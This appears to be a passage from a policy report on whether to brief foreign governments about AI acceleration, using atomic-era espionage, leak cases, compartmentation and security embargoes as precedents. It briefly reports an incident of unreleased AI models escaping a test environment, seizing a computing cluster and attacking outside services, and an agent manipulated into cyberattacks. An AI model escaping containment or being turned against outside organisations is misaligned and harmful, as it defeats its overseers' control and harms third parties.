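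President Harry Truman confirmed part of the secret to Stalin on 24 July, at the Potsdam conference in Germany. He walked over to Stalin during a break, without his own interpreter, and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. According to the Soviet foreign minister, Truman never used the word "atomic". Truman remembered Stalin saying that he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. Britain's foreign secretary remembered only a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter said that Stalin just nodded. As late as 1959, Truman insisted that Stalin had known nothing about the bomb.

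Historians disagree about how much the remark mattered. Marshal Georgy Zhukov recalled Stalin saying that evening that they must talk to Kurchatov about speeding up the work. Gordin, in *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, concludes from this that Truman seems to have accelerated the Soviet bomb. Holloway notes that three Soviet memoirs describe a similar reaction, but that Stalin didn't bring forward his planned attack on Japan until after Hiroshima. The written evidence suggests a small effect. Zhukov and the others published their memoirs long after the event, when they knew what had followed, and the decree that turned the project into a crash programme is dated 20 August, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima.

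Sources also differ on whether Soviet intelligence had expected an atomic attack. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, says Fuchs reported that the United States would use the bomb on Japan if the test succeeded. In the 2018 interview, Holloway said he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan.

| Question | What Moscow had from spying | What changed after Hiroshima |
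|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build a bomb? | A British report that said yes, which Beria doubted | Nobody could doubt it |
| How does it work? | Detailed data on plutonium and implosion | The US government published a general account of its methods |
| How much does it matter? | Leaders gave the project a low priority | Internal documents called it "Problem Number One" |
| Where will the uranium come from? | No assured supply | The new priority paid for a huge search |

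In terms of the worked example, Hiroshima raised *p*, but it probably raised *V* more. Soviet leaders already knew that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, but they had not grasped how much one would change their position in the world. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked much of the country. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

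The end of the war may explain part of this growth, since it freed people and money. It can't explain all of it, because Germany had surrendered by early May and the request that month was still for hundreds of people rather than hundreds of thousands.

Spying and public proof therefore helped the Soviet bomb project in different ways. Soviet scientists could probably have finished a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, according to Carnegie Quarterly. They tested one in August 1949, so the spies saved roughly two to three years. That saving depended on the crash programme, because a laboratory with a few hundred staff could not have turned Fuchs's information into a weapon. Even with the American design, the project ran two years behind Kurchatov's original schedule, partly because a reactor had to shut down for a year.

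Public proof also led Soviet intelligence to seek more information. In November 1945 a Soviet physicist visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr with 22 questions that the bomb scientists had prepared, according to a letter in The New York Review of Books. The letter defends a former Soviet spymaster's disputed memoir, but it cites Russian archives for the visit and for Kurchatov's view that the answers were valuable.

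A briefing on AI acceleration would be much weaker evidence than a destroyed city. It would be more like Truman's remark to Stalin, and a rival that already had sources inside the company might learn as little from it as Stalin did. The remark was also unusually vague. If Truman had given the bomb's design or the laboratory's location to a government without spies there, that government could have learned far more.

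### Thefts from AI companies

The clearest case of AI theft to reach a verdict is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, covering Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. As far as the charges show, he did not take model weights. While still at Google, he set up an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

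In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires a link to a foreign state.

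Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). For comparison, an engineer who pleaded guilty to stealing missile-detection technology was sentenced to 46 months, according to the Justice Department. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google*). He was appealing his conviction at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

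Ding worked on Google's technology, so he did not need official confirmation that it was valuable. Confirmation could still encourage people like him by raising what others will pay. He applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the programmes China uses to attract skilled people. A government that became sure that AI was accelerating abroad could make such offers more generous without asking anyone to steal.

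Few cases get as far as Ding's. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped a prosecution of the Chinese state-owned Pangang Group. Sanctions need less proof, and in February the State Department used a law against trade-secret theft for the first time, to sanction a Russian broker and two companies (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)). Court records will also understate state espionage, because the best operations don't lead to arrests.

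Official assessments cover more but disclose less evidence. The US intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It listed theft, hacking and recruiting talent among the ways China advances its technology, but didn't estimate how often attempts to steal AI secrets succeeded. By August 2026 the White House had also accused China of industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

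A rival can distill a released model by questioning it and training its own model on the answers, but it can't question a model that a company keeps for its own research. If the official confirmation is about an unreleased model, theft may be the only way to get its abilities quickly.

AI is also reducing the human labour that espionage requires. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Chhabra runs national security policy at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and was calling for tighter restrictions on them, but the company was also admitting that its own product had been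 misused.

If cheaper hacking lowers *C* from 6 to 1 in the worked example, theft becomes worthwhile at any belief above 10%. Confirmation would then have little effect on whether a rival tries, because even a rival that thinks the rumours are probably false would try. It could still affect how many people and how much money the rival commits.

### How well developers can protect model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides the standard way to compare defences. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop, and describes the largest operation in each class of attacker.

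| Level | Attackers | Largest operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

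RAND thought that no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from government security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it did not claim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders working for them. In 2026, IFP judged that well-resourced state-backed groups could already steal model weights, which implies that leading developers were still short of level 4. None of these sources is an independent audit. IFP also recommends that US agencies agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility, which suggests that developers have no shared official standard to meet.

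Confirmation could do harm even if a rival is already spying, as the difference between levels 4 and 5 shows. A foreign service may include AI companies among hundreds of routine targets. If confirmation persuades its leaders that one company is about to pull away, they may make that company a top priority and spend up to 100 times as much on it. A developer that could resist the routine operation might then lose its weights to the larger one. Stalin's government made a similar change after Hiroshima, though it was responding to the bombing itself and not to a briefing.

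RAND designed its levels around human attackers, but by 2026 developers also had to worry about their own models. IFP describes a July incident in which copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services. No foreign state was involved, but a company that can't contain its own agents would probably struggle against a state that uses similar ones.

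IFP recommends that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA jointly track foreign counterintelligence threats to AI companies and help the companies and their IT suppliers defend themselves. It also recommends closer software monitoring, physical surveillance, limits on which employees see which secrets, and operations to track and mislead industrial spies, including AI agents, all under a classified presidential memorandum.

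False trails could exploit the kind of doubt that held Beria back. They would also make honest briefings more dangerous. If a rival stole both planted documents from a company and an accurate account from a briefed ally, it could work out which documents were fake. The government would have to either mislead the ally in the same way or accept that one leak could expose the whole operation.

### Sabotage instead of theft

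Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival that cannot steal a lead may try to stop anyone from gaining one. They expect states to see a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) as a threat to their survival. Such states would begin with espionage and could move on to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the major powers, and that the fear of sabotage could deter anyone from racing for dominance.

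A second worry, on this argument, is that confirmation could lead a rival to sabotage the project. Suppose a rival expects to lose 100 units if another country's project reaches dominance, sabotage would prevent this half the time, and the rival would lose 30 units to retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the rival thinks the project has more than a 60% chance of success. An official account that raised the rival's estimate from 30% to 90% would lead it to switch from waiting to sabotage. Confirmation that research is merely going faster might not have this effect, since a project can double its pace without coming close to dominance.

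Superintelligence deterrence requires states to see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Computing power is a poor guide when a developer like DeepSeek can do well with less of it, and a decisive advance could come too quickly for anyone to detect. A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack over a false alarm. Spying harder to reduce these errors could itself raise tensions.

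METR's experience supports Arnold's objection, because even with Anthropic's cooperation its staff remained unsure what much of the evidence meant, and a foreign intelligence service would usually see less. But the objection is also a reason to brief rivals, since a credible account could prevent an attack over a false alarm. Such an account would remove the reason for sabotage if it showed that a company was years from dominance, but would give rivals a reason to attack if it showed that the company was only months away.

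### When confirmation could reduce spying

Some spying is meant only to find out whether the rumours are true. A government may recruit an employee or break into a network just to learn whether it is falling behind. If it receives a trustworthy answer, it has much less reason to do so.

The table uses the worked example's original values (*sV* of 10 and *C* of 6) to show how large this benefit is. It compares what a rival gains from attempting theft with how much learning the truth first would be worth to it. A rival that knew the truth for certain would attempt the theft only when the acceleration was real, and would gain 4 units each time.

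| Rival's belief | Gain from theft, or zero if not worth trying | Value of learning the truth first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.6 |

Raising a rival's belief from 60% to 90% cuts the value of finding out by three quarters, so the counter-case is right about that kind of spying. But it also raises the value of theft from nothing to 3 units. An official account reduces both values only if it lowers the rival's belief, for example by showing that the rumours are exaggerated. A rival would have good reason to doubt such an account, because a government with a real secret would also play it down.

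The counter-case is stronger if a rival has no realistic chance of stealing anything, or wants to know about acceleration mainly to plan its own defences. In practice it is weaker, because agencies rarely separate spying to learn about progress from spying to steal. An employee recruited to report on a company's progress can later copy files. A cautious agency will also use its spies to check what another government tells it.

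The atomic record offers some evidence on whether accurate information calms a rival. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Moscow learned from Fuchs's reports that the United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. Soviet leaders could see that these were too few to seriously threaten their country. This knowledge may have prevented panic, but it also made it easier for them to take a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe, and it did not slow their own atomic programme.

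Several people wanted to tell Stalin more before Hiroshima. Niels Bohr hoped that openness would lead to international control of atomic weapons. The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, recommended that he tell Stalin more than he eventually did at Potsdam, including the plan to use the weapon against Japan. Holloway once shared Bohr's view but gave it up because he thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him. He still believes that telling Stalin "what he already knew" might have left less bitterness between the two countries, although Stalin might also have heard it as a threat. Washington and Moscow held no substantive talks about the bomb until June 1946, ten months into the Soviet crash programme.

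## How compartmentation limits the spread of a secret

Klaus Fuchs could give Moscow the design of an atomic bomb and Donald Maclean could not, because their jobs gave them access to different parts of the secret. Compartmentation creates such differences on purpose, by dividing a secret into parts and admitting named people to each part only as their work requires. This limits how much one dishonest or careless person can give away, though it doesn't make anyone more honest.

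### The tools and their limits

The simplest tool is a list of named people. One official keeps the list, and nobody on it may discuss the secret with anyone who isn't. People are added only if they need to know the secret. Under Executive Order 13526, the US order on classified information issued in 2009, a person must have a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and an official task that requires the specific information. A clearance alone should therefore not give access, but a computer network with thousands of users rarely checks whether each reader needs the information.

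A special access programme adds stricter rules for one project. Only a few officials, such as the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence, can create one. They must find that the information faces an exceptional threat and that ordinary rules won't protect it, and they must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. For some programmes, even the project's existence is secret.

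Other tools govern what recipients may do with information. Under originator control, which US agencies mark as ORCON, a recipient may not pass information on without the supplier's consent. NOFORN bars release to foreigners, while REL TO, followed by country codes, permits release to the countries listed. A tearline is a version of a report for wider sharing that keeps the main judgement but removes details that could expose the source. US officials edited their intelligence on Russia's plans for Ukraine in a similar way before sharing it.

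| Tool | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Named access list | The circle growing without anyone noticing | A listed person who talks |
| Need to know | Browsing by people with a clearance but no use for the information | Misuse by people whose jobs give them broad access |
| Special access programme | Most outsiders learning that a project exists | A spy who is already a member |
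| Originator control | An honest recipient passing the secret on | A recipient who ignores the rule or whose own law overrides it |
| Foreign-release markings | Accidental release to the wrong country | A leak by a citizen, or theft from a network |
| Tearline | Exposure of the source if the text leaks | Doubt among readers who can't see the evidence |

The US rules on releasing intelligence to foreign governments are hard to follow even for specialists. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022), an Atlantic Council paper by a former British intelligence officer and a former US one, traces them through several directives. The main one, Intelligence Community Directive 403, leaves the decision to the agency that produced the intelligence, but military intelligence can fall under a separate Defense Department policy. One department directive has staff write reports with a presumption of release,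 except for anything that another policy forbids.

### Three wartime secrets

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted each of them to know only what their job required. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, found out what they had been making when they heard the news of Hiroshima.

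Project security officers still handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people. If we guess that the project employed an average of 80,000 people over three years, the rate is about 0.012% per person per week, close to the lowest leak rate tried in the basic model. But the officers could count only the cases they found, and most workers had little to reveal.

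Compartmentation was weakest at Los Alamos, which held the most valuable secrets. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss problems across divisions, because they could not design a bomb if each saw only part of it. This also gave Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, access to discussions outside his own division.

At Oak Ridge, secrecy created a physical danger. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, visited the plants and found staff storing enriched uranium in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction. The staff didn't know that uranium dissolved in water becomes dangerous in much smaller amounts. Segrè's colleague Richard Feynman then explained enough of the physics for them to work safely. An AI developer that hid an acceleration from its own safety staff would run a similar risk.

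The planners of the D-Day landings in June 1944 kept a list of everyone cleared to know the place and date. These people were called "Bigots", after the code word stamped on the papers. When German boats attacked a rehearsal off the English coast in April, ten officers with this clearance went missing. Commanders feared that the Germans had captured one of them, until searchers recovered all ten bodies. The list couldn't have prevented a capture, but commanders were able to use it to identify within hours which missing men knew the place and date.

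From 17 April, Britain also stopped most foreign embassies from sending coded messages or letting their diplomats leave the country. The exceptions included the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had an approximate date for the invasion that month, because the Allies wanted a Soviet offensive to follow it. The Allies did not tell Charles de Gaulle about the invasion of his country until 4 June. He was furious and withheld most of the French liaison officers who were due to land with the Allied forces.

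The handling of decrypted German messages, known as Ultra, shows how to let people use a secret without exposing it. Special units carried the decrypts to named commanders, then took back or destroyed the decrypts after the commanders had read them. Before attacking a convoy known only from Ultra, a commander sent a reconnaissance plane so that the Germans would think the plane had found it. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, by the end of the war, yet the public didn't learn the full story until 1974.

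Soviet intelligence learned of Ultra much sooner. Britain passed Moscow some warnings based on Ultra and disguised their source. But John Cairncross, who had earlier leaked the British report on the atomic bomb, worked at Bletchley for about a year and gave the Soviets actual decrypts, so the disguise did not hide the source from them.

### Administrators with access to everything

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both got around need-to-know limits through their computer jobs. Snowden worked for NSA contractors in Hawaii, for a time as a systems administrator. Systems administrators maintain a network and can often open files on it that are unrelated to their own work. A US congressional committee later estimated that he had removed about 1.5 million documents, far more than newspapers published.

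Some of this material had come from allies. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, reports that the leaks reduced what those allies' intelligence services could produce. An ally that obeyed every rule could still lose its secrets through a contractor in Hawaii. The NSA responded by requiring two people for some system administrators' tasks and planning to cut its system administrators by about 90%.

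Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, looked after computer systems at an intelligence unit. His job gave him a Top Secret clearance and access to the main US network for Top Secret material. Starting in 2022, he shared secrets with a small group on Discord, a chat service, first as typed text and later as photographs. The secrets reached the wider public in April 2023. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

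An Air Force investigation found that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need and had told him to stop, but hadn't reported everything they knew. He kept his access, and the leak went almost unnoticed for more than a year. A foreign intelligence service with a member in that chat group could have read the documents long before US officials knew they had leaked.

Both men were US citizens, and neither needed an ally's help. If a government keeps its briefing papers on AI acceleration on a large shared network, it may give more people access to the secret that way than by briefing foreign officials. For a secret that has to last only a few days, it is safer to keep printed copies in a locked room or to put nothing in writing.

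### What the restrictions cost

Most of the evidence on the drawbacks of compartmentation comes from interviews. Byman conducted more than 35 with US and allied officials and experts. He asked mainly about problems, though most interviewees valued US sharing. He found that US agencies often marked documents NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) by default. Agencies can punish an officer who shares something improperly, but rarely reward one who shares well. One foreign official said that information from their own service had come back marked NOFORN, which in theory barred them from reading it.

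Delay is easier to measure than lost trust. Agencies are supposed to answer routine requests for foreign release within seven working days, but a US official told Byman that the process "can be a day, it can be a month". A report that combines several agencies' material needs consent from each. If three agencies responded in turn and each took the full seven working days, the answer would take more than four weeks. Corbett and Danoy describe the US Defense Intelligence Agency waiting weeks just to confirm that the CIA or NSA had already shared a report with an ally.

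Byman notes that US agencies often bar the foreign release of long-term assessments, which would probably include judgements about the future pace of AI. An ally might therefore get detailed intelligence about a recent cyberattack but no forecast of how AI research will progress over the next year.

Australia's defence intelligence agency makes its finished reports releasable to the Five Eyes by default, and anyone who wants a stricter marking needs approval from a very senior official. Corbett and Danoy recommend that the United States do the same. This reverses the usual incentive, because restricting a report takes more paperwork than sharing it. A former senior US official told Byman that the country "no longer knows what its intelligence crown jewels are". Sharing by default wouldn't suit every secret, but it would help a government identify the few that deserve real protection.

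Byman finds that governments usually prefer to share secrets in pairs, because a larger group can discuss only what its least trusted member can keep secure. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States worried about lax Australian security and restricted access to intercepted communications so tightly that they excluded much of Australia's cabinet. A government today could brief a foreign prime minister on the same terms, but the prime minister couldn't do much with the information without telling the cabinet.

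Byman acknowledges that nobody can measure what better sharing would have achieved. He also interviewed people whose job is to share intelligence, and they see missed opportunities more clearly than they see the sources whom secrecy kept alive. But he agrees on the mechanisms with Corbett and Danoy, two former officers who worked inside the system.

### Advance warning of software flaws

A software company that finds a serious flaw in its product faces much the same choice as a government with a secret about AI. If it publishes the flaw before a repair is ready, attackers can use it, but if it tells nobody, its customers can't prepare. The usual compromise is an embargo, under which selected people learn of the flaw early and keep quiet until an agreed date.

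Embargo organisers try to keep the wait short. A mailing list that Linux developers use to share unpublished flaws allows embargoes of at most 14 days. The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in most modern processors, was longer. Researchers reported them in June 2017, and the companies involved planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But outsiders noticed that fixes were being made to Linux with unusual urgency and worked out much of the problem from them, so the companies had to publish on 3 January.

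The best-known standing programme is Microsoft's Active Protections Program, which since 2008 has given security firms details of flaws before the fixes are public, so that they can update their own products. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code based on information shared with members appeared online.

In 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. According to a security researcher at Trend Micro, Microsoft had told groups of programme members about the original flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. It released fixes on 8 July. Microsoft later said that attacks had begun as early as 7 July, and attributed some of them to Chinese state-backed groups. The fixes were incomplete, and a much larger wave of attacks followed about ten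 days later.

The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a contest in May, so other people knew it was possible, and skilled attackers could have found the flaws themselves. The press reported in July that Microsoft was investigating whether the programme had leaked. In August Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Chinese law has given companies 48 hours to do so since 2021. A recipient can't be relied on to keep a secret if its own law requires disclosure, so a government planning a briefing should check for such laws first.

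News of a critical flaw in Log4j, a free tool that many companies' software used to record events, also leaked early. A researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately to the tool's developers in late November 2021. On 9 December, before most organisations could install a fix, attack code appeared online. Within days, attackers were scanning the internet on a large scale for systems that still had the flaw.

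Someone who hears only that a widely used program has a serious flaw can now ask an AI model to look for it. A vague early leak may therefore be more useful to an attacker than it was a few years ago. A hint that a particular kind of training experiment succeeded could help a rival AI developer in the same way.

### How AI developers limit access

Developers apply similar rules to their own staff. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", a policy that allowed only people admitted to a project to discuss it. During work on the o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague had been admitted to the project before talking about it in a shared office. OpenAI also kept much of its technology on computers with no outside connection and used fingerprint checks for some rooms. Some staff found the policy hard to work with because people outside a project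 could learn almost nothing about it.

Anthropic's published measures focus on model weights. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to the weights and limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The speed limit works because weights are very large. Assuming two terabytes of weights and a limit of one megabyte a second, copying them out would take about 23 days, long enough for someone to notice. A one-page account of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing would leave in well under a second at the same speed, so the limit does not protect the kind of secret a political briefing contains.

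Anthropic tightened its rules after its models got into real computer systems during tests. A misconfigured outside test environment had let the models reach the internet in three incidents, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company now blocks outbound connections from its computing clusters by default and has cut the number of human and automated accounts that can reach the model weights.

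Automated accounts matter because AI agents can have access to a secret too. Anthropic's research index, for example, relied on Claude reading the company's internal records. An agent that can read all of a company's documents has the kind of access Snowden had as an administrator, and anyone who can give it instructions may be able to use that access.

Giving outsiders access also adds to the number of people who may know a secret. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the day the limited release began. By November, Anthropic had given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. These evaluators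 could help a government check a company's account of AI acceleration, but each of them is another person who can leak it. At the same time, Anthropic was limiting its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

### The June order against foreign nationals

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government tried a much blunter restriction on Anthropic's models. On 12 June it ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

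The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that this method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

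Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis for the directive. The Commerce Department regularly uses that law to send companies private letters requiring a licence for particular exports, such as chip equipment for named Chinese buyers. It had never used such a letter to cover everyone without a US passport. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the order extended rules on transferring technology to merely using it, which raised doubts about the order's legality.

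The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so no court had to settle those doubts while the order was in force.

Nationality is a poor substitute for need to know. The order would have removed a foreign engineer who protected the weights, while letting Americans with no reason to see them keep their access. It would not have stopped Snowden or Teixeira, who were both American. As written, it also cut off foreign experts who could check a US account, including staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. The government didn't publish the letter, but the order became public the same day because the company had to tell its customers why their service had stopped.

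### A plan for briefing five governments

Suppose the US government confirms that AI systems now do nearly all the research at a publicly traded American developer. It plans to announce this but wants to tell five governments first. Two are close allies with institutes that test AI models, two are allies without such institutes, and the fifth is a rival with leading developers of its own. This scenario and its numbers are invented.

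| Part of the secret | Who learns it | How long it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| The fact, and the time of the announcement | The leader and three named people in each allied government | 28 hours |
| The same fact | The rival's leader and three others | Two hours |
| Test results and the main doubts about them | Two experts from each allied institute | Months, perhaps longer |
| Names and dates of unreleased models | No foreign government | Until the developer publishes them |
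| Weights, training methods, security arrangements and intelligence sources | No foreign government | Indefinitely |

Officials would leave no papers behind and would make five separate calls, because a joint meeting would let 20 people discuss the secret with one another. Everyone briefed would first agree to keep it confidential and not to trade or bet on it. Leaders would choose their three people in advance, without hearing why, so that nobody could persuade a leader to add them later. The announcement would come soon enough that other ministers could wait for it.

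The experts need more than an assertion, but they don't need to know the methods. They could choose some research tasks, watch the system attempt them and see the scores. They could continue testing for weeks after the announcement, when only the details would still need protection. This would leave some doubt, as METR's visit to Anthropic did, and the experts should tell their leaders so.

Markets should be closed between the first allied call and the public announcement. The calls would start at 8 a.m. on Saturday in Washington, after US evening trading had ended, and the announcement would come at noon on Sunday. In winter that is seven hours before the Tokyo stock exchange opens, which gives investors time to read the statement. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the open after its November announcement, which suggests how much an official with a few hours' notice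 on a weekday could gain.

Market closing times don't prevent all trading on a secret. Saudi Arabia's stock exchange trades on Sundays, and cryptocurrency and prediction markets never close. A minister couldn't sell chip shares on Saturday night but could still bet on whether a company would announce something by Monday. The government could later ask prediction markets for records of unusual bets and compare the account holders with its list of people who were briefed.

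If 20 allied officials and experts know the secret for 28 hours, the basic model gives a leak risk of about 0.3% at the usual assumed rate of 0.1% per person per week. At 2.7%, the rate that would have given the Treasury's Mythos meeting a 50% chance of leaking, the risk is about 9%. If 200 people in Washington and at the developer already know, they add ten times as much risk as the foreign recipients at the same rate per person, so the same confidentiality and trading rules should apply to them.

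Spying is much harder to reduce this way. If each allied government has a 10% chance of being penetrated by someone with access to the secret, the chance that at least one of the four gives it to a foreign intelligence service is 34%. But that service would learn the news only 28 hours before it became public. The test results would stay valuable for longer, so only two governments receive them, which lowers the risk of their reaching a foreign service to 19%.

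Each government could also receive slightly different wording. Three phrases with two versions each make eight distinct texts, enough to tell five governments apart, and five such phrases would be enough for all 24 recipients. If a newspaper printed one of the texts, investigators would know which government to look at first. This fails if a reporter paraphrases, if recipients compare their copies, or if the leak never becomes public. Even a successful trace can't undo the leak, and it may identify only a government, which would then have to investigate itself. A public statement ready to release within minutes would be more useful on the day of a leak.

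The plan works only because the allies have to do very little. If Washington wanted them to join a pause in AI development, each would need perhaps 20 people for four weeks, and the leak risk for five governments would rise to about 33% at the usual rate. Governments could avoid this by agreeing now, before there is a secret, on what they would do if one of them confirmed a given level of acceleration. The later call would then be needed only to report that it had happened. Governments might hesitate to commit themselves in a hypothetical case, but traders could gain little from learning about such talks.

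### Telling everyone at once

The alternative is to skip the briefings and publish the information. Nobody abroad could then trade on early knowledge or feel slighted because a neighbour had heard first. People at the developer and in the home government would still know in advance, so their trading would need watching.

Publication removes the chance for governments to talk before they settle on their positions. An ally can't ask for a different date, correct a mistake or prepare its banks. A rival can't ask privately whether the announcement is a threat, and may have to respond in public within hours. A public statement would also have to leave out some of the evidence, because competing developers would read it.

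Anthropic released its June report on self-improving AI to everyone at once. The report called for developers in several countries to be able to verify one another's pauses, but Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that the word "China" never appears in its discussion of how to manage the transition. Officials in Beijing could read the proposal the day it came out, but they had no particular person to answer and no way to test privately what Washington would accept.

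A government can publish the fact that AI is accelerating and still consult foreign governments privately, if it has a channel for doing so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A similar channel could open for questions when the news is published. Because the news would already be public, the channel's staff would have to protect only what they added to it.
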